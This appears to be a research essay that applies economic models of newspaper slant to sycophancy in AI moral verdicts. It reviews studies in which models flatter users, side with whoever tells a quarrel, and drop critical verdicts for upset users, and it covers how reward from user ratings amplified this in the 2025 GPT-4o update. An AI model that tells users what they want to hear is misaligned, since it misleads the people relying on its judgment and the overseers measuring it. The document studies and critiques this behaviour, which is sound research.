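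### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided that this behaviour was not acceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

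OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believed that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

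This fits the distinction between the two audiences. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer to her own question, which she often can't check, and she sometimes has a stake in the verdict. Adding these ratings to training gave individual users more influence relative to the signals OpenAI already used for things like correctness and safety. OpenAI's account also fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that the direction of the effect depends on the reward, since it describes one reward that held sycophancy back and another that increased it.

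The episode is limited evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. But the episode does show that a late change to training can make a deployed model noticeably more sycophantic, so Yang and colleagues' result for three small models shouldn't reassure developers who add new reward signals late in training.

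The update also generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the company's pre-release checks measured sycophancy specifically. A small number of users who tried the new model before release seemed to like it. If they liked it partly because it agreed with them, this trial had the same bias as the ratings used in training and was unlikely to expose the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

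## What the models predict for AI moral verdicts and what has been measured

The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, which is roughly what the economists' models would lead us to expect. The models also make more specific claims about when an AI moral judge will slant its verdicts and which mistakes it will make. Six predictions follow from them:

1. Slant is largest where the audience is most confident. A newspaper whose evidence is right 80% of the time misreports 9% of contrary evidence when readers are 60% sure, and 36% when they are 79% sure. In approval training, the agreeing answer's lead in reward grows too, from 0.41 points if 60% of raters choose it to 2.2 points if 90% do.
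2. Verdicts move with the side of the person telling the story. Each party to a quarrel usually thinks the other was more at fault, so a system that leans toward whoever is asking will lean in opposite directions for the two of them.
3. Slant is larger on moral questions than on questions people can check. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper tends to slant less when readers may learn the truth, and raters who can look up an answer have less need to go by their priors.
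4. Errors concentrate where the audience is wrong. With readers 70% sure, the slanted newspaper errs in 37% of the cases where they are mistaken and 16% of the cases where they are right.
5. Raters score confirming verdicts as better judgment, even if they are trying to reward accuracy.
6. Slant shrinks as the system's own accuracy rises. The newspaper's slant falls from 21% to about 1% as the accuracy of its evidence goes from 80% to 99%.

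Several of these predictions would also hold if AI systems were simply giving people the agreement they enjoy. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a newspaper also slants toward what its readers believe, whichever side that is. But the slant depends only on how much readers dislike contradiction and how much they dislike slant, so it doesn't shrink when readers can check the facts or when the newspaper's data improve. An AI that imitates agreeable text could show almost any pattern in that text. Testing the predictions about checkable questions and accuracy would therefore tell us most about the cause of slant, but these predictions have the least evidence so far.

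### Answers that follow the user's confidence

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how closely AI models' answers track what the user seems to believe. It used 349 claims in seven areas, including historical facts, nutrition and morality. Two language models wrote 32 messages about each claim, posing as users who seemed doubtful, neutral or convinced but offered no new evidence. After 18 models had answered, the same two language models estimated the probability each user seemed to assign to the claim and the probability each answer conveyed. To make these estimates concrete, the instructions asked what someone who sincerely wrote those words would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim were true.

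For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted the line

logit(c) = a + k × logit(v)

Here v is the probability the user appears to give the claim, c is the probability the answer conveys, a is a constant for that claim, and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). The Pander Score is the average k multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the answers don't change with the user's stance, and a score of 20 means they shift about a fifth as far as the user's stance does.

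The theory of approval training predicts a line of the same form. Suppose raters choose each answer as often as they think it is right, so that an answer they are θ sure of has a reward lead of logit(θ). The reweighting rule that Shapira and colleagues analysed then gives

logit(P(agree) after training) = logit(P(agree) before) + β × logit(θ)

The slope, β, measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. The match is only suggestive, because the formula describes how often a model agrees, while the Pander Score measures how much support its answer conveys.

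In August 2026, the leading models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16. If a model with a score of 28 gives a claim a 50% chance when the user seems neutral, it will give the claim about 65% when the user seems 90% sure.

All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who writes that a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. They counted only requests where a good answer should question a false assumption. GLM-5.2 scored 70 on these requests and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. If the woman with the unpaid bill asked for help writing a message about what her flatmate owes her, she would be making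 this kind of request and would get a verdict without asking for one.

Most models' answers lean further toward users who seem surer, which loosely supports the first prediction. The results are weaker evidence about how the lean grows, because few users were nearly certain (the doubtful, neutral and convinced messages conveyed average probabilities of 19%, 46% and 78%) and fitting a straight line in log-odds assumes that the lean grows at a constant rate. The scores also depend on which model wrote the messages. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the messages written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, so Claude Fable 5's score of 1 is probably an average of a small positive slope and a small negative one.

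The scores can't separate concern for reputation from an audience's taste for agreement. The newspaper in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model also moves its report a fixed share of the way toward the reader's belief, though on an ordinary scale rather than in log-odds. An AI model that ignored both good evidence and the user's opinion would also score zero, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge.

### The same quarrel told to and about the user

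Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what users had done. Their most relevant test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the author's conduct in 51% of these cases. They also affirmed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Across the tests, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. (An earlier preprint by Cheng and colleagues gave 50%.)

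This is strong evidence of sycophancy but not of slant. An AI model might clear the poster because it judges everyone leniently, no matter who asks. People post on this forum because they are unsure whether they were wrong. If they are close to 50% sure, Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts hardly any slant toward them. Either the AI models infer more confidence than the posters have, or they respond to what posters would like to hear, even if the posters don't yet believe it.

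To tell leniency from slant, we need to know what the model concludes when it isn't replying to the author. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested this with 200 posts from the same forum. They first asked each of seven models to comment on "the narrator's actions", as if the author were a stranger, and took the majority verdict from five differently worded requests. They then sent the same post as a message from the user and classified the reply by whether it implied that the user had done wrong. The first step is close to asking about the unpaid bill many times in neutral terms, and its verdict stands in for the model's own signal.

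Between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical verdicts disappeared when the model replied to the person concerned. The post counts in this table follow from the percentages Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Faulted as a stranger | Of these, cleared as the user | Cleared as a stranger | Of these, faulted as the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 175 | 81 (46.3%) | 25 | 1 (4.0%) |
| GPT-5 | 143 | 58 (40.6%) | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
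| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 | 52 (27.7%) | 12 | 0 |

If the models were merely inconsistent, we would expect their verdicts to switch in both directions. They switched almost entirely toward the user, though the last column rests on few posts. A more serious problem is that the request about the stranger explicitly asked for a comment on the conduct, while the message from the user did not. A reply that offered sympathy but no verdict counted as clearing the user. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the model interpreted the request, and the rest from whom it was addressing.

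ELEPHANT, the advice benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, includes a test that keeps the task the same but presents a conflict first as one party tells it and then as the other does. According to the benchmark's abstract, models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The woman and her flatmate would each come away thinking the other owed the money. Retelling a quarrel can also change the evidence, since each side leaves out different things, so a careful judge who heard only one side at a time might sometimes honestly reach opposite verdicts. Li and colleagues' test avoids this problem because the words of the post never change. Together, the two tests provide good support for the prediction that verdicts change with the teller, which has better evidence than any of the other five predictions.

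A model might side with the user because it is trying to seem accurate, because it favors agreement, or because it learned polite habits from human text. Li and colleagues' other experiment helps a little to separate these explanations. They told the models that the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed or joyful, and measured how many more critical verdicts disappeared. Loneliness raised the share that disappeared by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. A user's loneliness is no evidence about who was at fault, and it doesn't obviously make her surer that she was right, so an advisor who only wanted to seem accurate would have no reason to consider it. An advisor who wanted to please or comfort her would take it into account, as would a model that imitates how people talk to someone who is upset.

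Li and colleagues found a similar result for opinions, using 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. When the user seemed to be in a bad mood, models that had disagreed with an opinion often stopped taking any position on it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the newspaper can't evade in this way because it has to print one story or the other.

### What the system knows about the user

A system can lean toward a user's beliefs only if it can tell what they are. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for about two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice, with and without this chat history, on ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster.

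When the models had no conversation history, the share of replies that suggested no wrongdoing ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Giving the model a short profile distilled from the student's conversations raised the share by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The raw conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models (12, 2 and 4 points), even though they contained everything in the profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that the information may matter less than the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profile.

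Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Adding ChatGPT-generated conversations about factual questions and writing tasks, matched in length to each student's history, made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9. Theories in which an advisor adapts to its audience, whether to build a reputation or to satisfy a customer, can't explain this. It looks more like a general effect of long conversations on these models.

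The results for political explanations fit the theory better. Students rated how closely explanations of policies on ten topics matched their own views. The history by itself made no significant difference, but when the model had inferred a student's politics accurately, the match was closer by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This supports the premise that a model's answers shift toward the audience's prior when the model can detect that prior. But a student might reasonably want an explanation that starts from her own concerns, so a closer match isn't always a sign of slant.

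### Whether people would have done the same

Human advisors flatter people too. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, argue that many features researchers find worrying in AI advice may also be present in human advice, and that evaluations need to compare AI with human advisors working under the same conditions. They object in particular to Cheng and colleagues' use of Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative and nearly any polite advisor would look sycophantic by comparison. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, but report that their result held when they used judgments from paid crowdworkers.

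Maier and colleagues compared AI and human advisors in an experiment with 572 people. Each decision-maker had a chance of winning £97 and chose how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those with an advisor first said what they planned to do. The AI affirmed the plan in 87% of conversations and the human advisors in 47%. Both kinds of advisor almost never challenged the plan outright.

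People in an ordinary chat often affirm each other, but much less than the AI did. The 47% is not far above the 39% that Cheng and colleagues found in human replies to general advice questions, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The critique is right that a human baseline matters, but in this case a wide gap remained even with a better one.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, worry that comparing AI models with people can mistake an unusual moral outlook for sycophancy, because the two may disagree about morality for reasons that have nothing to do with flattery. One model in their study, Qwen 2.5, found 42% of authors not at fault even when it treated them as strangers. If the forum had faulted those authors, Cheng and colleagues' method would have counted all those verdicts as sycophantic.

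These criticisms apply to different questions. We need to know what friends say to find out whether someone would get a franker answer from a friend than from an AI. Human verdicts can't show whether the AI is holding back its own assessment, because for that we need to know the assessment itself.

Maier and colleagues also tried to measure this assessment. When they put the donation decision to ChatGPT-5.5 directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. They conclude that the AI came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating their views.

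Some of that large difference may not be slant, because deciding what to do with one's own £97 is a different question from advising somebody else what to do with hers. An honest advisor might give away all of her own money and still think that a stranger with less may keep most of hers. The instructions to both kinds of advisor also included an example in which someone donated £47, which may have drawn their suggestions toward the middle.

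### Moral questions and questions people can check

We can't test the third prediction by comparing scores from different benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' study, for example, the final models scored higher on ELEPHANT's advice questions than on SycEval's mathematical and medical ones. But the difference could come entirely from how the tests define sycophancy, since only ELEPHANT counts warmth.

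Li and colleagues' two forums seem more promising because the procedure was the same for both. When models disagreed outright with an opinion, often one that contained misinformation, they almost never switched to full agreement with the user. At most, they usually found some merit in it, in 13% of cases for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama. In the quarrels, models completely dropped up to 46% of their critical verdicts. This seems to fit the prediction, but the scoring again complicates the comparison, because a reply that avoided the issue counted as clearing the user in a quarrel but as taking no position on an opinion.

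Botas and colleagues applied the same measure to moral and factual questions, with 50 moral claims and 50 historical facts among their 349 propositions. However, the headline Pander Score averages over all seven areas. Leaving out any one area didn't reverse the order of any two models whose scores clearly differed, but this is evidence about how the models rank, not about which areas have more slant.

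The prediction remains open. A fair test would compare factual and moral questions that the model answers equally firmly when nobody has expressed a view. In the woman's case, one question might be whether the flatmate paid in March, which a bank statement would settle, and the other whether the flatmate was wrong not to pay. If the model, asked neutrally, answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second nine times out of ten, we could then see which answer changes more often when the user insists on the opposite.

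Even then, the timing of the checking would matter. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper reports honestly because its readers may find out the truth later. A trained model learned its habits before release, from raters who may or may not have been able to check its answers. Telling it that the bank statement will arrive tomorrow should change its answer only if it has learned to respond to such information.

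### Where the errors fall

If we take each model's neutral verdict as the standard, Li and colleagues' table fits the fourth prediction. Llama, GPT-5 and Claude reversed that verdict in 28% to 46% of cases when it went against the author, but in only 0% to 4% when it favoured the author. Nearly all the errors therefore affect users who were wrong by that standard.

The evidence supports the prediction, with two reservations. The neutral verdict may be wrong, in which case softening it could bring the reply closer to the truth. Also, nobody asked the writers what they believed, so we have to assume that most hoped to hear they had done nothing wrong.

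Cheng and colleagues' 51% isn't enough to test the prediction, because the forum had faulted the poster in all 2,000 cases. We would also need to know how often the models blame people whom the forum had cleared. A model's overall error rate on a benchmark depends on how many of the posters were at fault. With Llama's rates from the table, a set of quarrels in which 80% of the posters were blameless would give an overall error rate of about 12% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 46.3%), while a set like Cheng and colleagues', in which all the posters were at fault, would give 46%.

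We can't tell from errors of this kind why a system slants, because any advisor that leans toward the user will make most of its mistakes when the user is wrong, whatever its motive.

### What people reward when they rate a moral judge

Cheng and colleagues' three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, support the prediction that raters treat confirming verdicts as better judgment. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a post whose author Reddit users had faulted, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. Participants rated the supportive replies higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the two experiments where the replies came openly from an AI, supportive replies raised trust in its ability by 6% to 8% and trust in its integrity by 6% to 9% on a standard questionnaire. In their comments, participants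 often called the supportive AI "objective", "fair" or "honest".

These words sound like judgments of accuracy, not pleasure, but people who enjoy a verdict may persuade themselves that it was fair, as participants in Thaler's experiment seem to have done with political news. One comparison slightly favours the accuracy account. If people mainly enjoyed the praise, the effect on quality ratings might be larger when they discussed a real conflict of their own than when they imagined themselves in someone else's. It was smaller, at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 for the imagined conflicts. This is weak evidence because the procedures also differed in other ways.

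A cleaner test would tell participants that the supportive AI and the critical one are equally accurate and then let them choose, but nobody has run one. The experiments also had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we know that participants preferred support to criticism, but not whether support raised their opinion of the AI or criticism lowered it.

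#### Trust without much influence on belief

Cheng and colleagues also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, while keeping the text identical. Participants trusted the writer more and rated the reply more highly when they thought it came from a person, but the supportive reply changed their view of who was right by about as much in both cases. This fits poorly with the economists' account, because readers who follow Bayes' rule should learn less from a source they trust less. However, participants who saw the advisor as more objective were more affected by its support, as the account predicts.

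In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a newspaper's slant stops growing because readers who expect it to agree with them give it less credit for doing so. But among Maier and colleagues' participants, those who reported more agreement and reassurance from their advisor tended to think it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisors. If users generally respond like this, the limit on the newspaper's slant won't apply to AI systems, and their slant could go a good deal further than the model suggests.

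#### People who prefer AI moral reasoning

Several studies have found that people rate an AI's moral reasoning above that of other people. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ethical advice with an expert's, taken from the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

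Such ratings measure reputation. They show that people find the advice acceptable and well argued and would probably listen to it. They may also show that the advice avoids faults ordinary readers notice, such as ignoring half the question. They don't show whether the verdicts are right, even when "correct" is one of the qualities rated.

Suppose a reader is 70% sure of her answer to each of many yes-or-no moral questions, and is right 70% of the time. One advisor always repeats her answer. Another honestly reports independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, and so agrees with her on 62% of the questions. If she can judge a verdict only by her own prior, she will give a credence of 0.7 to verdicts she agrees with and 0.3 to the rest. The advisor who repeats her answers will average 0.70, and the honest advisor will average 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 ≈ 0.55. She will rate the honest advisor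 much lower, even though that advisor is right more often.

Real readers also respond to arguments, so a good advisor can regain some of the approval lost by disagreeing with them. They respond to effort as well. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the AI as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, but the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65. Someone who types two sentences about how to split £97 will seem less thoughtful even if the advice is good. To learn about moral judgment from approval, researchers would need to know whether raters agreed with the verdict beforehand, and to analyze separately the cases where they didn't.

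### More accurate systems

Nobody has properly tested whether slant shrinks as the system's own accuracy rises, since that would require a measure of moral accuracy. Comparing models is a poor substitute. GPT 5.1 found no fault with the user in 41% of Jain and colleagues' conflicts, against 73% for the older and smaller GPT 4.1 Mini, which fits the prediction. But OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o between those two releases and had good reason to work on sycophancy directly, which could also explain the difference. Other comparisons point the opposite way. On Botas and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 and Claude Fable 5, a newer flagship from the same company, scored 19.

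The prediction also may not carry over from newspapers. A very accurate newspaper slants less because its honest stories already match what readers expect of a high-quality source. Approval training has no such mechanism. Better evidence could still help by making the model more consistent before approval training, since Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that approval has little effect on a model that almost always gives the same verdict.

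Li and colleagues made five neutral requests per post, which could be used to test this by checking whether unanimous verdicts hold more often than split ones once a user is involved. Maier and colleagues' result suggests that even consistent verdicts may not hold. ChatGPT-5.5 gave away the full £97 every time it faced the decision directly, but suggested far lower amounts in conversation.

### Users who grow more certain

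So far the audience's prior has been fixed, but what the system tells a user can change her prior. Suppose the woman is 70% sure that her flatmate was at fault. If she believes the AI is honest and right 80% of the time, a verdict in her favour will make her 90% sure. A later verdict against her from the same system would only bring her back to 70%, so it could no longer change her mind. If the system's reward also reflects how sure its users seem, her new confidence raises the agreeing answer's lead from 0.85 to 2.2 points. With β at 1, a model that would otherwise side with her in 10% of its answers would now do so in 51%, up from 21% before her confidence rose.

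*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the user is unbiased. In the paper's model, a person shares a guess with an AI, which responds with examples that would be typical if the guess were true. The person treats the examples as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose 100 people have heard about the same quarrel and think there is a 70% chance that the tenant was at fault. Of these, 70 tell the AI that they blame the tenant and 30 that they blame the landlord. The AI gives each person a detail it would expect if that person's guess were right, and such details support the guess four times in five. So 62 people receive a detail that counts against the tenant and become 90% sure he was at fault, while the other 38 become 37% sure. The average belief is still 70%, so the group has learned nothing,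 but most people are now further from 50%. If the AI keeps supplying details to fit each person's original guess, everyone will become more and more certain of their own guess.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a puzzle about number sequences. Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, said how sure they were, and then received another sequence from a chatbot. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might be given 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

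Only 5.9% of people using an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those shown random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of one instructed to confirm each guess. More people left the random condition without giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming condition), which may have affected the comparison but could hardly explain so large a gap.

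Number puzzles are very different from moral disputes, as Batista and Griffiths recognise. People come to a quarrel with stronger beliefs and more at stake. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' live chats about real conflicts. People who had talked to the supportive AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The chats had no neutral condition, so some of that difference could be due to the critical AI making people less sure of themselves.

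Maier and colleagues found no comparable effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advisor, and the differences were not statistically significant. The amount people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave afterwards. That doesn't rule out the feedback loop, because someone can give what she had planned while becoming surer that it was the right amount.

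## Checking verdicts after they are given

If a user sometimes found out that she had been wrong, she would be less likely to grow surer each time an AI confirmed her opinion. An advisor who expects her to find out also has a reason not to confirm a mistaken opinion. The calculations for the town newspaper have so far assumed that readers never learn whether the mayor sold the contract. Now suppose that they learn the truth with probability μ (mu) after reading the story, perhaps because a court publishes the mayor's bank records.

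### How much checking honesty requires

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, only a normal newspaper makes mistakes. When readers learn that a story was wrong, they therefore know the newspaper is normal, and its reputation falls to zero. If the story turns out to be right and readers expect honest reporting, its reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.56, whichever story it printed.

Consider a normal newspaper that has found evidence against the mayor. If it began 70% sure that he was innocent, as its readers did, the evidence leaves it 63% sure that he is guilty. When nobody checks, clearing him gives it a reputation of 0.53 and accusing him gives it 0.44, so agreeing with readers is worth 0.089. When somebody does check, an accusation has a 63% chance of earning 0.56 and a story clearing him has a 37% chance, so honesty is worth 0.146 on average. If the newspaper's profits rise in proportion to its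 reputation, it reports honestly when

μ × 0.146 ≥ (1 − μ) × 0.089

This holds when μ is at least 0.38.

The general result, Proposition 1 in Gentzkow and Shapiro, is that a normal newspaper always prints what it finds when μ is above a threshold, μ*. Below the threshold, it buries some contrary evidence, but less as μ rises. In this example, slant falls from 21% when there is almost no checking to 17% when μ is 0.1, 11% when it is 0.2 and 5% when it is 0.3.

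A newspaper that started out undecided about the mayor would need less checking. The same evidence would make it 80% sure of his guilt, so honesty would be worth 0.333 when somebody checks, and the threshold would be 0.21. A newspaper that shares its readers' prior trusts contrary evidence less, so the risk of a check gives it less reason to print that evidence. An AI that learned from text written by the same sort of people who judge it is probably closer to the newspaper that shares its readers' prior.

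The table shows the threshold for other priors, again with evidence that is right 80% of the time.

| Readers' prior θ | μ* if the newspaper starts undecided | μ* if it shares the readers' prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.79 | 31% | 90% |

Occasional checks therefore help least when readers are most confident and the newspaper agrees with them. If both are 79% sure that the mayor is innocent, contrary evidence makes the newspaper only 52% sure of his guilt, so it expects a check to prove it wrong almost as often if it accuses him as if it clears him. Checks work better on a trusted newspaper, because it gains little by agreeing with its readers and loses a lot if they catch it in a mistake. When both sides are 70% sure, a newspaper with a reputation of 0.9 needs only a 12% chance of a check to report honestly, while one with a reputation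 of 0.01 needs 51%.

Approval training probably needs more checking than a newspaper does, because a wrong answer loses one comparison rather than a whole reputation. Suppose that a share μ of the comparisons come from raters who know the right answer, and that the other raters choose the answer they agree with 70% of the time. If the model's evidence against the raters' view has a 63% chance of being right, the agreeing answer wins with probability (1 − μ) × 0.7 + μ × 0.37. That stays above one half until μ reaches about 60%, compared with 38% for the newspaper. Even then, the model would report only the direction of its evidence, since Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster hides how strong the evidence is even though everyone sees the weather.

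### Evidence from forecasts and news

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of quick and certain verification. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies by Murphy and Winkler, who found that when forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time, and that temperatures fell within forecasters' stated ranges almost exactly as often as predicted. A forecaster who predicted snow in New Mexico in July would surprise her audience, but they would know the next day whether she was right.

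People also act on weather forecasts, and a wrong one can spoil a harvest. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that audiences may be less tolerant of flattery when the stakes are high. They therefore turned to sports, where fans feel strongly but usually have little at stake. They measured how often the New York Times sports editors picked each team in American football games from 1994 to 2000, after allowing for the betting odds. If the editors wanted to please local fans, they should have favoured New York's two teams. They picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often.

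This is only mild evidence for verification, because many readers of the New York Times support other teams, and we don't know whether the same editors favoured the Giants when making claims that no result could contradict, such as that a coach deserved to lose his job. Gentzkow and Shapiro also examined the picks of six Boston Globe writers from 1983 to 1994. They favoured the local team, the Patriots, more than the average team, though it wasn't their favourite.

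Some financial analysts' forecasts are easier to check than others. Lim found in 2001 that analysts' earnings forecasts were more optimistic for small companies and for those whose earnings and share prices had been volatile. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that errors are harder to detect when earnings are volatile, so analysts can bias their forecasts more without being caught. Lim instead argued that analysts make optimistic forecasts to please companies and get information from them. Other researchers have found that the bias shrinks as the earnings announcement approaches. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, but it could also be because analysts know more by then.

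For competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro used recordings of local television news from the 30 days before the 2000 American presidential election, covering 74 stations in 58 cities and their surrounding areas. They measured each station's bias as

(Bush's speaking time / both candidates' speaking time − 1/2)²

which is 0 if both candidates spoke for equally long and 0.25 if only one spoke. Each additional station with local news went with a fall in average bias of about 0.006, or a third of a standard deviation. Allowing for region, population, income and the total time given to the candidates didn't remove the relationship. Since they averaged each station's own bias, two stations that leaned in opposite directions did not cancel out, so the result is hard to square with Mullainathan and Shleifer's prediction that rivals move apart.

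Equal time is a poor measure of accuracy, however, because an honest station might give more time to a candidate who was making more news. The number of stations may also reflect something else about a place that affects its news, and the estimate is only barely statistically significant after controlling for population. All of this evidence concerns questions whose answers someone can eventually look up, or conduct that can be timed.

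### Rivals as a check

Readers may learn about the mayor's bank records from another newspaper. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of competition, one newspaper breaks the story, and its rivals then find out the truth and publish their own reports. Each reader may read one of these later reports or none. If a share φ of readers see a later report, and readers would otherwise learn the truth with probability μ₀, then the total chance of verification is

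μ = μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)φ

Suppose μ₀ is 0.1 and a newspaper's threshold is 0.38. If 20% of readers see a rival's report, μ is 0.28 and the newspaper will still slant a little. If 35% do, μ is about 0.42 and the newspaper will be honest. By Proposition 3, slant never rises as independent rivals enter, and it disappears once there are enough of them.

The rivals tell the truth because they care about their own reputations and already know the answer. A newspaper that is certain of the facts has no reason to imitate a better-informed one, as long as there is some chance that readers will learn the truth anyway. Rivals who want to damage a competitor may lie about it if nobody can check them. But if they need proof that is hard to get before they can contradict its story, the same wish gives them a reason to look for that proof.

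A rival can also act as a check before it publishes. CBS held back photographs of torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq for two weeks at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and decided to broadcast them when it learned that Seymour Hersh was working on the story for the New Yorker. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that CBS delayed because of government pressure, not its viewers' beliefs.

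The result changes if one company owns all the newspapers and they are all of the same quality. A later report that contradicted the first would prove that the owner's newspapers were normal, so each of them confirms the original story, whatever its own information. Adding more jointly owned newspapers therefore has no effect on slant (Proposition 4). This depends on the newspapers sharing one reputation. If their quality could differ, the owner might let one newspaper's reputation suffer to improve another's.

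#### When one AI grades another

Evaluators often check an AI's verdicts with an AI grader, a model that scores another model's answers, like the automated judge in MoReBench. If the same developer built both, publishing the grader's objections would embarrass the developer, as with the jointly owned newspapers. The developer might still want to see those objections privately and fix the problem. Proposition 4 is therefore a reason to distrust the scores developers publish about their own systems, but it has little bearing on the tests they run for themselves.

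Shared mistakes are a problem in both settings, and they can occur without any motive. Suppose a judge and a grader are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a verdict they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the grader repeats the judge's verdict in half of all cases and decides independently in the rest, the figure falls to 86%. If the grader always makes the same mistakes as the judge, agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 80%. Two models that started from the same base model, or learned from the same raters, may be close to the last case.

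Using a grader from another company removes the conflict of interest, but the two models may still make the same mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same human writing and then on human approval. The rivals in Proposition 3 are useful because they have found out what the mayor did. But a rival AI has read the same story about the unpaid bill and has no better way to tell who was at fault.

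#### Competition between AI systems with different biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a different reason to expect competition to help. They don't require any AI to know the truth or to share the user's aims. They assume instead that the user's aims are close to some weighted average of the aims of the available systems:

u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

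Here u is the value to the user of action a when the true state is y, U₁ to Uₖ are the values to the k systems, the weights w are nonnegative, and c is a constant. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which wants the patient to recover but also favours one company's drugs. If every relevant company has an AI, a simple average of the AIs' aims cancels out the commercial preferences and leaves the doctor's own aim.

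Collina and colleagues prove that under this assumption, and some conditions on what the user can learn from talking to the systems, competition gives her nearly as good a result as one perfectly aligned AI would. The extra conditions aren't needed if she tries all the systems, works out how well she would do with each, and then uses only the best.

Two requirements limit this result's use for moral verdicts. The systems' biases have to differ in a way that lets them cancel out. If every system leans toward whoever is asking, any weighted average of them will too. The user also has to measure how well each system serves her during the trial period. A doctor can see whether patients recover, but the woman with the unpaid bill would have to judge the verdicts by her own opinion of who was at fault, which would favour the system that agrees with her most.

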